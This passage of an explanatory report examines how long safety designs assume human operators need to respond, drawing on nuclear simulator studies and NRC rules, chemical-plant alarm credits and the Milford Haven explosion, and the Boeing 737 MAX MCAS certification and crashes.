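Faster teams tended to miss slightly fewer steps, though the difference could easily be chance. Across malfunctions, however, teams tended to miss more steps in the events where they acted sooner. They took their first action almost immediately after fuel damage but missed 8.7% of the required switch operations, compared with 2.8% for the slow loss of vacuum. Beare and colleagues suggest that operators may have relied on memory in the fast events and consulted the written procedures in the slow ones, but nobody recorded when operators consulted them. With only eight malfunctions to compare,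 the pattern may not hold up. It illustrates why a quick start is a bad measure of success, and the researchers advised against using a time standard as the only basis for choosing between people and automation.

### From the simulator to the plant

Operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. When the feedwater controller failed, eight teams responded before the alarm, which sounded about eight seconds into the fault. Beare and colleagues doubted that as many would respond that early during an ordinary shift.

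The teams were also larger than usual. Two or three people normally ran a reactor, and the clock stopped as soon as any one of them acted. Suppose each operator independently has an even chance of working out the fault within a given time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94% with four operators and 75% with two. A smaller crew therefore tends to be slower even if its members are just as good.

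The measured times also run only to the first action, so designers could compare them with the minimum wait but not with the time needed for the whole job. None of the ten malfunctions involved a suitable series of switch operations, so the study did not test the figure of 45 seconds per manipulation.

A later Oak Ridge report with the same main title, *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, compared simulator times with times from real events. Krois and Haas summarise the results. Experienced operators at boiling-water reactors were six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the plant, and their times varied less. For less experienced operators at pressurized-water reactors, simulator times were at least as long as plant times. Simulator and plant times were more alike in a further analysis that used records from the plant the simulator copied.

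Krois and Haas call these findings suggestive but not conclusive. Their caution is justified, because plant staff usually logged actions to the nearest minute and often wrote the entries afterwards. Such logs cannot reliably show whether a ten-second action took six times as long in the plant or only twice as long.

If the factor of six applied to every malfunction, the 95th percentile for a turbine trip would rise from 54 seconds to 5.4 minutes, and the four slow malfunctions would take between 30 and 39 minutes. Ten minutes would then be enough for faults with a clear alarm and a drilled response, but far too little for the others, and even the European half hour would not cover all of them. But a long response time in the plant doesn't necessarily mean that operators couldn't have acted sooner. In slow or ambiguous situations they may wait until they clearly have to act, as Beare and colleagues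 acknowledge, and waiting can be the right decision.

The Oak Ridge programme's final report, *Safety-related operator actions*, moved away from first actions. It proposed a computer model that combined simulator results, plant records and an analysis of each task to predict a distribution of times to complete an action correctly. That is much closer to the time required than anything the 1982 study measured. Krois and Haas describe the model as only an initial effort.

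### A standard, but no new regulation

N660 became a full standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, in 1984. That standard, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), kept the time tests. If an action could not pass them, the designer had to provide automatic protection or redesign the system. The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), applied to events that shut the reactor down automatically. Its stated aim was to give operators intervals within the range of "empirically valid response times". It described its figures as minimum values for design, not predictions of how long operators would take.

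The current edition has a different emphasis and drops the word "design" from its title. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how to identify a plant's time-limited manual actions, calculate and validate the time they require, and track it afterwards. A plant's crews and procedures change over the decades it runs, so a time validated once may not stay valid. ANS reaffirmed this edition in October 2024.

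Meanwhile the NRC had to decide whether to impose criteria of its own. It had listed the question as a generic safety issue in 1978, and the NRC's *Item B-17* sets out the estimate that its staff made in March 1982, before the boiling-water results came out. They assumed the following failure rates:

| Who or what acts | Assumed failures |
|---|---|
| Trained operators, in the stressful early period | 1 in 100 demands |
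| Trained operators, later on | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Automatic safety controls | 1 in 10,000 demands |

On these figures, automating an early action makes it a hundred times more reliable. The staff nevertheless expected only a modest benefit, because they assumed that machines already performed 90% of the early actions and that new criteria would automate half of the rest. They estimated that the criteria would avoid 7,800 man-rem, a measure of the combined radiation dose of everyone exposed, across 143 plants. The cost would be $72 million, or about $9,200 per man-rem avoided. The issue received a medium priority, with a warning that the result could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

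The estimate also appears to apply the same discount twice. The staff started with the share of risk that comes from operator error, then multiplied it by the share of actions that operators perform. But all the risk from operator error already comes from actions that operators perform. Without the second discount, the benefit would be about 38,000 man-rem, nearly five times as large, and the cost per man-rem would fall to about $1,900. The correction is smaller than the uncertainty the staff had acknowledged, but it makes automation look considerably more cost-effective.

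The NRC closed the issue in March 2000 without new requirements. Its staff concluded that other changes since 1978 had dealt with the safety concern. Operators had better training, including simulators that matched their own plants, and each plant had examined its own vulnerability to severe accidents. Emergency procedures had also changed. The crews in the 1982 study had to recognise an event before they could choose the right procedure. Newer procedures start from symptoms, such as a falling water level, so operators can begin a useful response before they have a full diagnosis.

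These are plausible ways to reduce both delay and error, but they leave open the original question of how long a design should manage without operators. The decision left the United States with an industry standard on the subject but no new rule from the regulator.

### Operators as a backup for software

Digital protection systems raised the question again. A reactor has several redundant sets of protection equipment, so that one can fail without disabling the rest. If they all run the same software, a single hidden design error could disable them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The plant may then need a backup that does not share the error, either another machine or a person.

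NRC guidance from 2007 allowed designers to rely on operators for a protective action if the plant would not need it within the first 30 minutes. The figure resembles the European one, but it applies to common-cause software failures. The NRC treats these as beyond the design basis, so designers may analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of deliberately cautious ones.

For actions that the plant needs sooner, the NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2008) set out a way to justify relying on people. The designer breaks the task into steps, including diagnosis, and estimates the time for each. The designer also sets a margin, which can equal the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. Every licensed crew then performs the task in a simulator that matches the plant. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus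 the margin must be shorter than the time available.

Suppose operators have 20 minutes and the worst single error would take 5 minutes to correct. A crew that finishes in 14 minutes passes, because 14 plus 5 is 19. A crew that takes 16 minutes fails, even though it met the deadline, because 16 plus 5 is 21. If the designer cannot find a manual strategy that passes, the plant needs an automatic backup.

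This method has clear advantages over N660. Its margin depends on the task rather than the severity of the event, in line with the Oak Ridge results. It also allows for a wrong action, though only one. Its weakness is that it relies on simulator tests, where crews still expect trouble. Testing every crew accounts for differences between crews, but not for the difference between a drill and a real emergency.

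The NRC also warned against carrying over the times in ANSI/ANS-58.8 unchanged, because engineers had validated them on analogue controls. Computer screens can change how long a manipulation takes. Under the same 2008 guidance, for example, operators using controls built into computer-based procedures should have to take at least two separate actions to operate any equipment. This helps prevent slips but may add time to every step.

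The NRC's current review guidance is *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). It centres on a policy that the NRC's commissioners approved in May 2023. The policy accepts either automatic or manual backup "within an acceptable timeframe" but does not specify a number of minutes. It also lets a plant omit a separate backup if the designer can show that other measures are adequate or that the failure would add little risk. A separate NRC review plan gives replacing automatic actions with manual ones as an example of a change that calls for a human-factors review.

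Operators can serve as a backup only if they can see what the plant is doing. The 2023 policy therefore calls for control-room displays and manual controls that the same software error is unlikely to disable, unless the designer can offer something equally safe. If an error starts only part of the emergency cooling while the display shows all of it running, operators may take longer to find and correct the problem than if the protection system had failed completely and started none of it.

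## Chemical plants: when an operator's response to an alarm counts as protection

For each hazard in a chemical plant, engineers work out how long a fault would take to cause an accident and whether an operator who hears an alarm could prevent it in that time. If so, the safety analysis can count the operator's response as a layer of protection, alongside relief valves and automatic shutdowns. Chemical plants have no general rule like the 30 minutes for nuclear reactors.

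### Process safety time

Process safety time is the interval from a fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) takes this definition from IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. The operator gets only part of this interval. The table uses invented figures to show how the interval is divided for a tank that keeps filling because its inlet valve has failed open and for a reactor that has lost its cooling.

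| Stage | Tank | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| From the fault to the alarm setting | 10 min | 20 s |
| Delay in the sensor and alarm | 1 min | 5 s |
| Left for the operator | 35 min | 120 s |
| Valve travel | 2 min | 10 s |
| The plant's own lag | 2 min | 25 s |
| **Process safety time** | **50 min** | **180 s** |

The lag is how long the plant keeps moving towards the accident after the valve has closed. Liquid already in the pipe still runs into the tank, and chemicals already in the reactor still give off heat.

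Akintoye and Harrow estimate the time from the alarm setting to the accident by dividing the distance left to the danger point by the speed of approach:

$$t = \frac{x_{\text{limit}} - x_{\text{alarm}}}{r}$$

If the tank's alarm is set at 8.2 metres, the tank overflows at 9 metres and the level rises 2 centimetres a minute, $t$ is 40 minutes. If the reactor's alarm is set at 150°C, its limit is 190°C and the temperature rises 15°C a minute, $t$ is 160 seconds.

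Akintoye and Harrow also call this shorter interval the process safety time, although the standard measures that time from the fault. An engineer who takes the tank's 50 minutes, measured from the fault, and counts them from the alarm will overestimate the operator's available time by ten minutes. The formula also assumes a constant rate. A reaction that accelerates as it heats up will reach the limit sooner than an estimate based on its early rate, so Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates with a simulation of the plant.

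### The tenfold credit

Layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of a fault by each protective layer's probability of failure. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 years and would always cause an accident if nothing stopped it. If the operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten, the accident happens once in 100 years. Adding an automatic shutdown that also fails one time in ten reduces this to once in 1,000 years.

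An alarm and the operator's response usually get credit for a tenfold reduction in risk. Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a company that claims more than a factor of ten has to treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. The arrangement then comes under the standard IEC 61511, as an automatic shutdown does.

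An operator's response to an alarm earns credit as protection only if it is independent of whatever caused the fault. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, give no credit when the operator who made the original mistake must also correct it, because the tiredness or poor instructions behind the mistake may persist. Rajeshkumar (2026), in *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, states the same condition, but in an example where an operator closes a valve by mistake, he gives the resulting alarm the full tenfold credit with no mention of a second person. If the same operator has to answer the alarm, the credit is lost and the automatic shutdown has to be ten times as reliable.

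The alarm also needs to work. In 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed and exploded. Akintoye and Harrow recount that the high-level alarm did not sound because a level sensor had failed. The separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed.

### How many minutes are enough?

Guidance differs on the minimum time an operator should have to respond. Akintoye and Harrow cite 20 to 30 minutes from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. Bridges and colleagues, who are safety consultants, want more than 10 minutes if the operator has to investigate in the plant and more than 5 if they can stay in the control room. They also prefer the whole response to take no more than half the process safety time.

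The tank meets both standards. The operator has 35 minutes, which is more than EEMUA's minimum. Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes for a decision on a simple unit and 10 on a complex one. Even with 10 minutes to decide, 8 to walk to a valve and start closing it, and the delays in the alarm, valve and plant, the response takes 23 minutes. That is within the 25-minute limit, which is half the process safety time, so the analyst can credit the alarm if it is independent and the operators have trained for it.

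The reactor fails on both, since two minutes is less than half the shortest decision time that Bridges and colleagues allow. An automatic shutdown would need about 40 of the 160 seconds available after the reactor reaches the alarm setting, nearly all of it for the sensor, the valve and the plant's lag. The designer should therefore automate the response.

Akintoye and Harrow studied a distillation column at a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. They simulated an overheating compressor, rising pressure in the column and a falling liquid level at its base. In all three cases the time from the alarm to the danger point was well below 20 minutes, so none of the alarms could count as protection. The compressor's alarm was set at 80°C and its limit was 120°C, so an operator would have had at least 20 minutes only if the temperature rose by no more than 2°C a minute.

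The ten-minute figure comes partly from nuclear plants. Bridges and colleagues cite 1983 estimates that a control-room worker has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with at least 10 minutes, and 99% with 40. But a layer credited with a tenfold reduction in risk can fail at most 10% of the time, and misdiagnosis alone uses up that allowance. If the alarm, the valve or the operator's action also fails 5% of the time, independently of the diagnosis, the layer fails 14.5% of the time. A ten-minute minimum is therefore lenient unless the diagnosis is easier than in a reactor.

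If the operator has less than 15 minutes, Bridges and colleagues ask for a calculation or a drill to support the credit. The calculation starts with a very low error rate and multiplies it to allow for lack of practice and poor conditions. An operator who practises a response once a year, in otherwise good conditions, fails about 2% of the time. If the time available is only two-thirds of what the task normally needs, the rate rises tenfold to 22%, and the response loses the credit. A 12-hour working day multiplies the rate by five, which is also just enough to lose the credit. These multipliers come partly from a nuclear method and partly from the consultants' own data, so the calculation is a rough screening test.

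### Ninety-eight drills without a failure

Bridges and colleagues consider drills the better evidence. They publish results from research done around 2010 at plants in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. The drills took place on all shifts, with little warning.

| Company | Alarms | Drills | Average response, by alarm (min) | Time allowed (min) |
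|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 | 2.2–2.3 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 4.9–6.3 | 15–30 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 4.9–7.0 | 15 |

Every operator did the right thing in time. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of 98 successes in a row would be only about 1 in 20, so the pooled results easily support a failure rate below 10% under these conditions. They are much weaker evidence about any single alarm. Company B drilled each of its alarms five times, and operators who failed one time in five would still pass all five drills about a third of the time.

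Even the quickest of the twelve responses took longer on average than the two minutes available in the reactor example, so relying on an operator's response there is far from feasible.

However, the card removed much of the difficulty. The researchers did not test whether operators would notice the alarm, and each operator had one problem to solve while an observer waited for the answer. The American operators passed every drill while working 12-hour shifts, which are a serious handicap under the consultants' own multiplier, so either the multiplier is too harsh or the drills were too easy.

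### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain. About five hours after the storm, the liquid had spread into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded.

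HSE's investigators found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast to read each alarm, let alone work out its cause. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings because it made the operators' response less effective. The control-room screens also lacked an overview of the process, which might have shown that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. With a false valve reading and no overview, the operators had little to help them tell the cause from its many symptoms.

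The fault took hours to cause an explosion, far longer than any minimum time in the guidance, so the operators did not lack time in the ordinary sense. HSE criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators could have shut it down without first finding the faulty valve.

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives an idea of how far the alarms exceeded what two people could handle. It describes hour-long simulations with refinery operators and pipeline controllers. Participants averaged 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 arrived. At the higher rate, a new alarm came every 20 seconds, so a queue built up. Participants kept time for the more important alarms by spending less on the others.

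One person spending 26 seconds on each of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have needed about two hours. Two operators could have dealt with about 50 of them in 11 minutes. These estimates are optimistic, because the people in the experiment had no other duties.

The alarm rate at Milford Haven was extreme, but rates high enough to create a queue are common. The same article cites an HSE study in which 95% of control consoles had average monthly peaks of 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes. EEMUA's guidelines describe more than 20 alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset as hard to cope with. The problem persists. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, names alarm flood as a safety issue in its report on a September 2022 fire, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

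### One operator, many credits

Layer of protection analysis examines one accident scenario at a time. In slides on the method, HSE (2016) points out that this analysis does not account for other demands on the operator's time, so HSE's specialists ask about them separately.

The omission matters most when one upset sets off several credited alarms. Suppose three alarms each need 6 minutes of an operator's attention, about the average in company C's drills, and each has a 15-minute deadline. Each passes comfortably when assessed alone. But if all three sound together and one operator handles them in turn, the third response finishes at minute 18, three minutes late. The analysis has counted the same operator's 15 minutes three times. A separate automatic shutdown for each hazard would avoid this delay, because the shutdowns can act simultaneously.

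A recent simulator study shows how sharply performance can fall when alarms multiply. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. The hardest was a cooling failure with an alarm flood, in which participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The researchers divided them into four groups with increasing levels of support, and used a statistical model to estimate the chance of success:

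| Support | Simple fault | Moderate fault | Fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 69% | 22% |
| Alarm prioritisation | 99% | 87% | 52% |
| Prioritisation and on-screen procedures | 99% | 86% | 36% |
| Prioritisation, on-screen procedures and AI advice | 98% | 91% | 31% |

A tenfold credit requires at least 90% success. Every group reached that on the simple fault, but only the group with AI advice reached it on the moderate one, and no group came close to it during the flood. Participants had to last 18 minutes rather than complete a single action by a deadline, so the result does not directly test the minimum times in the guidance. Experienced operators would probably do better. In the experiments that Chemical Processing describes, professionals and students were about equally fast at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but professionals were twice as fast at 20.

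The time participants took to switch the affected control to manual did not help predict whether they succeeded. The number of alarms was the best predictor in the model behind the table, but the alarms may partly be a result of failure rather than a cause, since someone who is losing control of a reactor will set off more of them.

AI advice made people faster on the simple and moderate faults, but had no clear benefit in the alarm flood. The ranking of the three supported groups in the flood is unreliable, because a second model from the same data put the AI group first, at 45%, and the differences in error rate between successive supported groups could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that prioritising alarms helped, because the group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group without support.

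Older research suggests that plants should be careful about how they reduce alarms. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. showed people an alarm every 1, 4 or 8 seconds and varied the share of important alarms from 2% to 10%. How well people detected the important alarms depended on the rate but not on the share. Removing irrelevant alarms should therefore help mainly by making alarms less frequent. Stanton et al. also warn that some schemes for reducing alarms have had disappointing results, apparently because they removed information operators needed for diagnosis.

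## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certification that assumed pilots would respond in seconds

An operator who has two minutes to answer an alarm has too little time to count as protection under the guidance for chemical plants. Aircraft manufacturers, however, may count on a pilot to respond within a few seconds, and that assumption affects how they build the aircraft.

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, the manufacturer rates the severity of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure may make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's work. A catastrophic one would probably kill several people and destroy the aircraft. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American aviation accidents, describes how these ratings determine the requirements for equipment, procedures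 and training.

The rating often depends on how fast the crew responds. Suppose a faulty motor pushes an aircraft into an unrecoverable dive after 8 seconds (the figures here are invented). If the manufacturer expects pilots to switch the motor off within 4 seconds, the fault only adds to their workload. If it expects them to take 10 seconds, the same fault is catastrophic, and the design needs a second sensor or a motor that cannot move as far.

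Aircraft certification assumes that pilots respond quickly, which lets designers provide less equipment, so the aircraft is less safe if the assumed response time is too short. The 30-minute rule for reactors has the opposite effect, because it assumes that people are slow and makes designers provide more equipment.

### Where the seconds came from

The FAA publishes its assumptions about pilot response in advisory circulars, which tell manufacturers how they can show that a design meets the regulations. The best-known assumption is that pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure for it within four seconds. (The stabiliser is the small wing at the tail, and it runs away when its motor drives it towards one end of its range.) The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the product of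 an 18-month investigation, traces the four-second figure to a 2014 circular on autopilots and related systems. Collision alerts rest on a similar assumption, of five seconds.

The FAA's flight test guide assumes, more vaguely, that if a failure makes the controls heavy, the pilot will take "immediate action" to relieve the force, for example by adjusting the stabiliser (trimming). On that assumption, the manufacturer can treat the heavy force as brief.

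The origin of these numbers seems to be unknown. After the accidents, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine the certification. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), recommends that the FAA update its guidance on how long pilots take to recognise and react to failures. In passages that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes, the reviewers said they found no studies to support the guidance, noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer, and questioned a reaction time of three seconds. If those three seconds start when the pilot recognises the fault, the four-second figure leaves one second for recognition.

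In *Response Timing*, a 2019 proposal written at NASA, Haworth, Feary and Mumaw suspect that some fixed response times come from outdated regulations. Others may have survived because they worked for older aircraft that pilots flew mostly by hand. This is a plausible guess. A fixed delay lets engineers compare aircraft under the same conditions in flight tests, but three seconds can still be a bad prediction of when an airline crew will understand a fault.

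### A function most pilots had never heard of

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

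The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the false reading persisted, MCAS would start again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the motor.

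In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing later told airlines that each movement could last up to 10 seconds. If the motor takes 10 seconds to move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a steady rate, a pilot who responds after 4 seconds has 1 degree to undo, and one who responds after 10 seconds has 2.5. At the same rate, the original limit would have stopped the motor after 2.4 seconds, before either response. The redesign therefore made a slow response at low speed much more dangerous.

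A few hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Most 737 MAX pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that depended less on pilots reacting quickly. The version on an Air Force tanker used two sensors and moved the stabiliser once per activation, and the pilot could turn it off by pulling back on the control column.

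### Four seconds, or more than ten

In 2012, two Boeing test pilots tried an unwanted MCAS activation in a flight simulator during a wind-up turn, a steep turn that the pilot keeps tightening. One, with help from the other crew member, recognised the problem and reacted in about 4 seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to reach the cutout switch and could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. An engineer then asked colleagues whether to raise the hazard rating to catastrophic, assuming that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

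Boeing kept the lower rating, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found. Its assessments of the unwanted activation show how much depended on the pilot:

| Flight condition | Pilot's response | Boeing's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Immediate, by assumption | Major |
| Wind-up turn | About 4 seconds, with training and teamwork | Hazardous |
| Wind-up turn | More than 10 seconds | Catastrophic |

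Boeing repeated the 10-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone passed it to the FAA. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX programme said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

Two pilots are far too few to establish a distribution of response times, but they can cast doubt on one. Suppose response times follow a lognormal curve with a median of 4 seconds. The table shows how likely it is that at least one pilot in a pair takes more than 10 seconds, for the three values of $\sigma$ used earlier:

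| $\sigma$ | Share of pilots over 10 s | Chance of at least one in two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 7% |
| 1.09 | 20% | 36% |

The result fits a wide spread much better than a narrow one. Both men were test pilots in a simulator, where failures come as little surprise, so airline crews would probably be slower.

The 2012 test does not show that 10 seconds was the limit on the aircraft that airlines flew, because it took place at the edge of the flight envelope, over three years before the redesign. Boeing did repeat its simulator assessment of the hazard after the redesign and left the rating unchanged. The test is better evidence of how much pilots vary than of how much time was available in the accidents.

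The four-second figure comes from the FAA's guidance and from the typical response time in Boeing's simulator. The NTSB lists four of the assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment, and none of them contains a number. Boeing's written assumption was that pilots would act immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised.

### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. The NTSB reconstructed both flights from the preliminary accident reports:

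| | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading compared with the right | About 20° higher | 59° higher |
| First warning | Column shook during take-off | Column shook shortly after lift-off |
| First MCAS movement | 10 seconds, once the flaps were up | 9 seconds, once the flaps were up |
| First use of the trim switches | After the movement ended | About 3 seconds after the movement ended |
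| Next MCAS movement | About 5 seconds after the pilots stopped trimming | About 5 seconds after the captain stopped trimming |

On both flights, the pilots first used the trim switches at least 10 seconds after the stabiliser began to move, and on the Ethiopian flight the delay was about 12 seconds. That is around three times what the guidance assumed. They may well have pulled on the control column sooner, as a natural first reaction.

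Slow responses do not explain the Lion Air crash. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight, and the crew countered it every time, although not fully at the end. If response time ends at the first correct action, the crew responded each time. But they never took the action that would have ended the problem, because they did not work out what was causing it.

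Earlier in the flight, the crew had extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. The movements resumed when they retracted the flaps. Knowing about MCAS would have given the crew a good reason to leave the flaps out, and would have helped them more than a few extra seconds to respond.

A different crew had handled the same sensor error on the aircraft's previous flight, but not within a few seconds. They countered several MCAS movements, the first of which lasted 10 seconds, before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain disconnected the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

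By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had ordered airlines to tell crews to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them after the second MCAS movement. But the captain had only partly undone the first movement, so the nose still tended to drop and the crew had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the motor appears to have been reconnected. The crew then briefly tried twice to raise the nose, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down for the last time.

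A late response can therefore make the remaining task harder as well as delay it. If the pilots switch off the motor early, the aircraft is still close to balanced, but if they switch it off later, they have to hold a heavy column. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the Lion Air crash, describes a simulator test of this effect. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the test showed that two MCAS activations with no correction made the column too heavy to move.

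Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of mechanical and design faults and inadequate pilot training, DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* says they also wanted manufacturers to allow for a more diverse population of pilots. That recommendation matters for response times because a less experienced airline pilot may need much longer than the four seconds a skilled test pilot takes.

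### Alerts and surprise

Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly in the simulator tests instead of simulating a failed sensor, so the tests left out most of what the accident crews experienced. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and noticed the nose drop, all of which pointed to the stabiliser.

On the accident flights, the failed sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and made the captain's and first officer's instruments show different speeds and altitudes. Boeing later listed nine possible effects in a bulletin to airlines. Several of these effects have their own checklists, and the Lion Air crew that landed safely went through three. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

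The stabiliser's movement was misleading too. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, and crews had practised for a motor that keeps running. But MCAS stopped when the pilots used the trim switches, then started again after a pause.

Boeing's tests, like the chemical-plant drills with alarm cards, measured how fast people act once they know what is wrong, but most of the difficulty in the accidents was in working out what was wrong.

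Surprise can slow people down further. The FAA defines startle as an uncontrollable reflex that raises heart rate and blood pressure when a sudden event violates a pilot's expectations. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines, told Congress that startle "interferes with one's ability to quickly analyze the crisis". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen, which used a simulator to examine whether startle training improves pilots' reactions to unexpected situations. Gillen concluded that pilots take 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after a startling event.

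If that is right, a four-second response window ends long before a startled pilot can think clearly. Pilots may still be able to act in the first minute, since pulling back on a column takes little thought, but diagnosis is likely to suffer most. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS movements repeated for six minutes, which is too long for the initial shock to explain. Confusing alerts and missing information about MCAS are better explanations for the delay.

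The danger from multiple alerts was already known. An FAA team warned in 1996 that secondary alerts could hide the main failure from the crew. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed probes, and French investigators found that the succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry had found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

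### "No process violation"

Boeing argued that it had followed accepted practice. It told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and the NTSB agreed that these assumptions were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that its treatment of MCAS had involved "no process violation". Its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. A draft FAA review in early 2019 also found no breach of the rules.

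In a scathing report, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called Boeing's silence about the 10-second test inexcusable but conceded that Boeing "was not required to share this information", as quoted in Business Jet Traveler.

After the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a single failed sensor did not leave the aircraft without a backup, because the trained pilot was part of the system. Pilots do act as a backup, and accident records understate how often this works. Joslin points out in *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale* that safety databases classify pilots' errors in detail but have no standard way to record when pilots rescue a situation. The Lion Air crew that landed safely made one such rescue.

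However, this backup was not independent of the fault, although an operator's response in a chemical plant has to be. A single bad sensor reading activated MCAS and also set off alerts that made MCAS hard to recognise, so the pilots were less likely to respond quickly when they needed to. They had also never heard of MCAS, so they could not be fully prepared to respond to it.

According to the NTSB, the FAA's guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly partly because manufacturers must show that their warnings and controls minimise crew errors. The regulations also require manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive, but Boeing had not examined the alerts from a failed sensor together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that Boeing did not update some certification documents after the redesign, and that meeting every applicable regulation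 does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

Boeing's defence is therefore better as an answer to the charge of breaking rules than as a justification of the design. It also suggests a flaw in the rules, because it implies that another manufacturer could have made the same mistake and passed certification. CBS News reports that Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

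### From assumed times to measured ones

The most important changes to the 737 MAX reduced the need for a quick response. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. The pilot can always overpower it with the control column. FAA (2021) lists the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activations as the first two safety issues in its review. The *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, from a regulator outside the United States, covers the whole flight control system and treats the interaction between pilot and aircraft as critical.

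The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. The next month, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the design and failure modes of systems that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The law closes much of the gap in disclosure, but regulators still need to know how fast crews will respond when such a system fails.

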